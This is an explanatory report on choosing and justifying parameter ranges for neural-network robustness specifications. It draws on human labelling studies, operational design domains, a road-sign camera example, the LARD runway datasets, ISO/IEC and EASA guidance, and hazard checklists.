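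Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. The texts from two well-known attacks, including one text in which "riveting" had become "baffling", averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues had people rate pairs of words, and then 100 changed texts at each of five levels of sentence similarity. They chose 0.9 for words (one of the attacks had used 0.5) and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate was still above 50% on every dataset.

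The same classifiers thus look very fragile under one threshold and fairly robust under the other. A robustness figure for images could depend just as much on the parameter range, if the true label changes across much of that range.

The new thresholds are still averages, so some texts that pass them may have changed in meaning. An edit that preserves a text's meaning can also change its label. Morris and colleagues mention a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but may change its correct class.

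Asking people for the label itself avoids this problem. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) did this with 378 people and nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the changed texts and 88.78% of the originals. The comparison matters because people mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so the attacks don't explain the whole 28% error rate on the changed texts. For four of the nine attacks, the difference from the originals was not significant.

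### Refuting a range

The standard specification requires the original label for every parameter value in C, so a single transformed image with a different true label can refute it. If nine out of ten people read a 6 as a 9 when it is rotated by 150 degrees, a range that includes 150 degrees is wrong for that 6. This holds only if viewers determine the true label. On the source-object reading, relabelling cannot refute the range because the label depends on the original object.

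The image should come from the software that the specification describes, at a recorded parameter value inside C. Labellers should not have seen the original, and they need the option to say that they can't tell. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) counts "unsure" answers separately from changed labels and reports how much the judges agree beyond chance. An audit should do the same, because a changed label and an unclear one call for different repairs to the specification.

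No sample of images can prove that a range preserves the label. A search like that of Tramèr and colleagues can miss a harmful change, as theirs often did. Random sampling, unlike a search, gives an estimate of how common such changes are, but it can't rule out rare ones. If *DILLEMA*'s 300 images are a random sample, one changed label among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, at 95% confidence.

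A sweep of rotation angles comes closer to proving that the label doesn't change. If people read a digit as a 4 at 28 degrees and at 29, they will almost certainly read it as a 4 at 28.5 too. This assumption about human vision is safe, but it covers only the digits that people saw. An auditor who finds no changed label should report how many images people labelled, how they were chosen, and how high the rate of changed labels could still be.

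## Deriving ranges from the operating conditions and the task

People can test a range that an engineer has already chosen, but their answers don't show which changes will occur in use. To cover those changes, the engineer has to first state the operating conditions (the operational design domain), then list the physical causes that can change the image under those conditions, find a limit for each cause, and convert the limits into values of the parameter c.

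Torens and Gupta (2025) list allowed altitudes, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geofence (a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross) as typical entries in an operational design domain for AI in aviation. One of their examples limits operation to between 10 am and 2 pm. A verifier can't use this limit until someone works out how the height of the sun affects the image and converts the hours into a range for brightness.

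The task also limits the range. If a car has to read a sign from 50 metres away to brake in time, the range has to include the small, slightly hazy sign visible at that distance, but it need not include the much smaller one at 500 metres.

### A worked example

Suppose a car has a camera that reads road signs. The camera may sit up to 2 degrees out of level on its mount, the road may slope sideways by up to 3 degrees, and the sign may lean by up to 5 degrees on its post. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would come from the mount's drawings, the road design rules and a survey of signs. All three causes turn the sign around the camera's line of sight, so near the centre of the image one degree of tilt produces one degree of rotation. Other causes need a conversion. For example, if the car's nose pitches by 3 degrees, a distant sign moves up or down the image by f·tan 3°, or about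 52 pixels for a focal length f of 1,000 pixels.

If all three causes reach their limits in the same direction, the sign turns by

2 + 3 + 5 = 10 degrees.

This rarely happens, so engineers often use the root-sum-square instead:

√(2² + 3² + 5²) = √38 ≈ 6.2 degrees.

The formula works because the variances of independent causes add. If each limit is three standard deviations of a normal distribution, then 6.2 degrees is three standard deviations of the total, and about 0.27% of tilts exceed it. If each cause is instead spread evenly between its limits, about 8% of tilts exceed 6.2 degrees.

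Independence is a strong assumption here. A camera that sits 2 degrees out of level tilts every image from that car by the same 2 degrees, so for this car the 2 degrees belong outside the square root. The range becomes 2 + √(3² + 5²), or about 7.8 degrees. Road slope and sign tilt may also be correlated. A post set square to a sloping road leans the same way as the car, and the two tilts cancel in the image. If posts on such roads tend to lean the other way, the tilts add.

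The 10-degree limit is the natural choice for the standard specification, and the 6.2-degree limit fits one that allows a small probability of error. Both are much smaller than the ±30 degrees used in the MNIST studies. A network that fails only at 25 degrees would fail the ±30 specification because of images this camera never takes. The ±2 degrees that Pei and colleagues used would exclude most of the possible tilts.

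One more correction is easy to overlook. The specification rotates a photograph, and the sign in that photograph may already lean. If it leans by a degrees, the rotations that cover all tilts from −10 to 10 are

−10 − a ≤ c ≤ 10 − a.

For a sign that leans by 4 degrees, c runs from −14 to 6. If nobody has measured a, c must run from −20 to 20 degrees to be sure of covering every case, but that range also includes tilts of up to 30 degrees, which never occur in the camera's images.

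The derived range is valid only while the limits behind it hold. Those limits can be broken if, for example, a mechanic knocks the camera out of alignment or a flood loosens a row of posts. For this reason, Torens and Gupta include supervision of the environmental conditions during operation among the points in certification guidance.

### The approach to a runway

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published parameter ranges for *LARD*, a dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. Before generating images, they used aeronautical standards to define a six-parameter approach cone, the set of positions and orientations an aircraft may have during a landing. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) revised the cone in *LARD 2.0* because the original sampling method had produced unrealistic landings.

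| Parameter | Ducoffe and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | about 150 to 5,600 m | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Sideways angle of the path | ±4° | ±3° |
| Downward angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | ±10° | ±24°; ±18.5° in the last 2,500 m |
| Roll (one wing down) | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m; ±15° down to 2,500 m; ±10° after that |

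(The two versions measure distance from slightly different points on the runway.)

Ducoffe and colleagues assume a nose camera that faces straight ahead, so when the aircraft rolls by 10 degrees, the image rotates by 10 degrees. A pilot can judge whether that is a realistic roll on final approach. A verification study that used ±30 degrees for runways more than 4,500 metres away would have an operational reason for that range.

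However, neither version traces each limit to a particular standard or measurement. Bougacha and colleagues describe their cone as tighter. Its sideways path angle is, but most of its other angles are wider, and at 5,000 metres its roll limit is three times the other version's. Both versions describe normal landings, so even ranges based on operating conditions can differ by a factor of three, depending on who sets them.

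Bougacha and colleagues kept the domain restricted to good weather, partly because some of their image sources can't simulate night or bad weather. The restriction makes the sources easier to compare, but those limits would be a poor reason to leave fog out of a landing system's specification.

They did check that the runway stays visible, choosing images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels so that runways remain recognisable at 6,000 metres. At that distance, with their 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels wide. At a quarter of that resolution, the same distance limit could include images in which nobody would find the runway.

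In this task, the operational design domain also determines the correct answer. The detector should find the runways that the aircraft could be approaching, so when the aircraft leaves a runway's cone, the detector is no longer required to find that runway, even though it looks almost the same. Bougacha and colleagues therefore define an extended domain for cases in which a parameter is between one and two times its normal limit.

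Bougacha and colleagues compared two networks. One, trained only on runways inside the normal domain, still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended domain (57%). The other, trained on both groups, found 95%. Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that falls with missed runways and false alarms. The second network's was lower on the normal domain (0.63 compared with 0.70) because its extra detections counted as false alarms. When they used a score that accepts either a detection or a miss for runways in the extended domain, the two networks scored almost the same. The specification forms that permit several answers treat ambiguous images in the same way.

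### Parameter sweeps without operating limits

Researchers working on a real product don't always derive their parameter ranges. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people from a taxiing aircraft. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. They tested brightness shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction, in steps of 0.1, and contrast changes of up to 90%, in steps of 10%. They give no derivation for these values.

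The share of images with a proof depends heavily on the range. For contrast, it was 96% for changes of up to 10%, 73% for up to 50%, and 21% for up to 90%. For brightness, it fell only from 98% at ±0.1 to 87% at ±0.5. Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network copes better with brightness and contrast changes than with noise, because outdoor conditions are unpredictable. But without operating limits, an engineer can't tell whether the 96% or the 21% applies to contrast. The images came from a project that recorded video on 400 flights, and the spread of brightness and contrast in those recordings would be a good place to look for limits.

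*DeepCert*, by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), is a tool for testing and verifying networks against what they call contextually relevant changes, such as haze, blur and contrast. For haze, each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength, from 0 to 1. For each image, DeepCert searches for the ε at which the network starts to fail. On German speed-limit signs, the most accurate of six networks on clear images was no longer the best once ε exceeded about 0.7. Engineers can therefore choose the network that suits their conditions, but they have to know how much haze to expect.

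Physics can supply that number. A common definition of visibility in fog is the distance V over which the fog removes 95% of the light from a beam. After d metres, the share of light that remains is 0.05^(d/V), so

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

If the operational design domain allows visibility down to 200 metres and the car must read the sign from 50 metres away, ε goes up to about 0.53. If it allows visibility down to 100 metres, ε goes up to about 0.78, and the other network becomes the better choice at the hazy end of the range. (The values in an ordinary photograph are not proportional to the light, so both numbers are approximate.)

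The full scale from 0 to 1 would be a bad range because at ε = 1 the image is one solid colour and no sign is visible. In the experiment by Paterson and colleagues, one class of sign seemed almost immune to haze because both networks they examined classified the solid colour as that sign.

"Contrast" also refers to two different changes in these studies. Elboher and colleagues stretch or shrink each pixel's difference from a mean value of 0.2585. Paterson and colleagues only stretch differences from 0.5, and they clip values that fall outside the pixel scale. An engineer who copies a contrast range therefore has to copy the formula too.

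Documented derivations for cars and medical devices are harder to find. An ISO/IEC standard describes how repeated scans of one patient differ because the patient's orientation changes slightly, the room lighting changes, an object causes a reflection, or later processing adds noise. These are the kind of physical causes from which ranges could be derived, but the example gives no numbers.

### What official texts ask for

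That standard is 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It requires developers to describe a network's domain with clearly defined attributes, and recommends that the robustness specification put bounds on them. The text on domains and stability doesn't prescribe the bounds. It mentions a car that should remain a "car" when its image is rotated by up to 5 degrees, but only to explain what a local property is, so citing the standard as the source of a 5-degree range would be a misreading.

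ISO/IEC also recommend stability properties, which require a constant output, where the expected behaviour has some regularity. This criterion is close to checking whether the label stays the same, but much vaguer. The standard also allows an open-ended version, in which the developer looks for the largest domain on which the network is stable. As with the largest certified range, the developer still needs a number to compare the result with.

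The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning its guidance on machine learning into formal rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

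In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence, including robustness tests, that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter requirement in the agency's guidelines, under which developers must demonstrate that they have covered the whole operational design domain without critical gaps.

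The guidance separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning part. For a landing system, the operational domain might include a maximum crosswind, and the network's operational design domain must then include the yaw angles that this wind causes. Deriving the ranges mostly means translating the first domain into the second. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but offers only limited guidance on this translation. EASA thus seems to let developers choose the ranges, as long as they can justify the domain.

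In April 2023, EASA and the aerospace company Collins published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods. According to EASA, it deals with the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. In slides from Collins, Cofer (2023) describes the project's practical example, a network that estimates how much longer a component will last. A range from that example would apply to the inputs of such an estimate, so it provides no precedent for rotating or brightening an image. Cofer also asks how a system responds to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain, and LARD's extended domain would be useful for answering that question.

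### Finding causes that the list has missed

A derivation can be correct at every step and still leave out a cause. For example, someone who considers only mounts, slopes and posts will not derive a range for dirt on the lens.

The CV-HAZOP checklist helps with this. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to computer vision. HAZOP is an established safety procedure for finding out how a complex system could go wrong. The analysts divide the system into locations, such as the light sources, and list the parameters of each location (AIT, 2014). They then combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination may describe a hazard.

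The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has several entries for the number of light sources. "No" describes a scene without light, in which the sensor may record only its own thermal noise. "More" can mean an overexposed image, or too few shadows for a program that relies on them. "Less" can mean that parts of the scene are too faint. An engineer who had planned one brightness range for the sign camera would learn from these entries that lighting problems can also affect only part of the image, which a uniform brightness shift doesn't cover.

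The same procedure works for the camera's position. The guide word "more" might remind the engineer that a heavy load in the boot tips the car backwards, and a guide word for change over time might remind them that vibration blurs the image. In the worked example, tilt and vibration would each need their own range.

Nine experts spent a year on the checklist and listed more than 900 possible hazards, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. Some evidence suggests that the hazards matter in practice. When Zendel and colleagues tested six programs that estimate depth from pairs of images, the programs did worse than their own average where the hazards occurred. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with nine programs and five datasets, and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult. It also listed test cases that none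 of the datasets covered.

A checklist can't guarantee that every cause has been listed, and it doesn't set the size of any range. It includes hazards such as total darkness, for which no range makes sense because the object is no longer visible. For each entry, the engineer still has to decide whether the cause can occur in the operational design domain and how strong it can get.

### Conditions that change the label

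Operating conditions determine which images the sign camera receives, but not whether a transformation changes the correct answer. On round blue signs in much of Europe, an arrow pointing right means "turn right", and an arrow pointing down to the right means "keep right". A rotation of 45 degrees turns one into the other. If the signs in both photographs are level, the overlap limit is half that angle, 22.5 degrees. The derived range of ±10 degrees therefore creates no contradiction, but the ±30 degrees used in the MNIST studies would require both answers for the same image.

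The problem is worse when the signs in the photographs already lean. If they lean by up to 10 degrees, two photographs of the different signs may be only 25 degrees apart, and the limit falls to 12.5 degrees. The range of ±20 degrees, meant to allow for unmeasured tilts, exceeds this limit and would therefore contradict itself. Measuring the tilt of each photograph avoids this, because the rotated copies then never lean by more than 10 degrees.

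Sometimes the operating range extends beyond the label-preserving range, as with the digit tile that can land either way up. Shortening C would leave these images without any requirement. The engineer can instead write a specification in which the required answer varies, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain and make sure the system detects it. The engineer can also give the system more information. In the worked example, a level sensor in the car could measure the camera's roll and let the software rotate the image back. This would remove the effects of the mount and the road, leaving only the sign's own lean of up to 5 degrees.

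For blur or haze, the engineer can compare the operating range with the range that people tolerate. If the operating conditions allow more haze than people can see through, that part of the range needs a different requirement.

### Digital brightness and real light

Converting a physical limit into an image parameter works only if the digital change resembles the physical one. Digital rotation resembles physical rotation around the line of sight, but digital brightness changes are a poor match for physical ones.

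Elboher and colleagues, like many others, brighten an image by adding the same number to every pixel, but brighter light multiplies the sensor's readings. Suppose dark asphalt reads 0.1 at the sensor and a white line reads 0.4. If the light doubles and the camera's settings stay the same, the readings rise to 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference between them grows from 0.3 to 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both gives 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves the difference unchanged. The camera also alters the values before it stores the image, by adjusting its exposure and lightening dark tones. A constant shift is closer to the effect of stray light, which adds light evenly across the image.

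Elboher and colleagues' formula also doesn't keep pixel values within the image's scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can raise a pixel from 0.8 to 1.3. In a real overexposed image, that pixel stops at 1 while darker ones keep rising. Such an image may lie outside the specification, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it.

Photographs taken in low light are also noisier relative to their brightness. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Darkening a daylight photograph on a computer doesn't add this noise, so a proof for digitally darkened images may not apply to photographs taken at dusk. Shadows and headlights also change only parts of the scene.

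For a better conversion, the engineer can photograph the same scenes at the lowest and highest light levels in the operational design domain, fit a digital change to each pair, and record how far the result is from the real photograph. Multiplying the pixel values, with a cut-off, will probably fit better than shifting them by a constant. The specification can then allow small additional pixel changes to cover the remaining mismatch. If the changes needed are large enough that they could alter the label, the engineer needs a better model of the light.

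### Limits that never occur together

Separate limits for each parameter form a box, and at some of its corners every parameter is at its worst at once. The root-sum-square corresponds to an ellipsoid inside the box, since it treats all causes being extreme at once as unlikely. With six parameters, an ellipsoid that touches every side of the box fills only about 8% of its volume.

In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues allow a roll of 30 degrees at 5,000 metres, but only 10 degrees close to the runway. A specification with one roll range and one yaw range for all distances would have to use ±30 and ±24 degrees throughout. In the last 2,500 metres, about three quarters of its combinations of roll and yaw would lie outside the operational design domain, so a network could fail because of a steep bank just above the ground.

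Angles can also interact. If an aircraft rolls by 30 degrees and then pitches by 15 degrees around its own tilted axis, its nose swings sideways by about 7.6 degrees. Bougacha and colleagues found this when labelling their images. They generated scenarios with each angle within its limit, but the resulting yaw could fall outside its limit, so they added tolerance margins.

Changes that are harmless alone may also destroy the label when combined. Suppose the digits on a sign differ from the background by 0.6, and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Haze with ε = 0.53 reduces the difference to about 0.28, and dusk at 30% of the light reduces it to 0.18, both still above the noise. Together they reduce it to about 0.08, which is below the noise, and a small sign may become unreadable. Haze does occur at dusk, so the engineer can't exclude the combination from the specification.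 If people can't read the sign in those conditions either, the system should decline to answer.

The results of Elboher and colleagues give an idea of how much combining perturbations affects a network. They tested brightness shifts and noise, in the form of norm balls, on 1,097 images. They proved the network robust for 90% of the images with brightness shifts of up to 0.4, for 21% with noise of up to 0.05, and for 6% with both together. Many of the noise tests ended without a verdict, so the last two figures may understate the network's robustness.

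Elboher and colleagues' search method also helps here. If a network fails within a small range, it also fails within any larger range that contains it, and a proof for a large range covers all the smaller ranges inside it. On a grid of noise and brightness limits, the boundary between proof and failure for one image therefore looks like a staircase. They could deduce 59% of the results without running the verifier by following this boundary. An engineer can compare the boundary with the combinations that occur in operation, for example low noise with a wide brightness range by day and more noise with a narrower brightness range at dusk. The engineer needs proofs for both of these combinations, but not for the larger one that pairs the dusk noise with the daytime brightness range.
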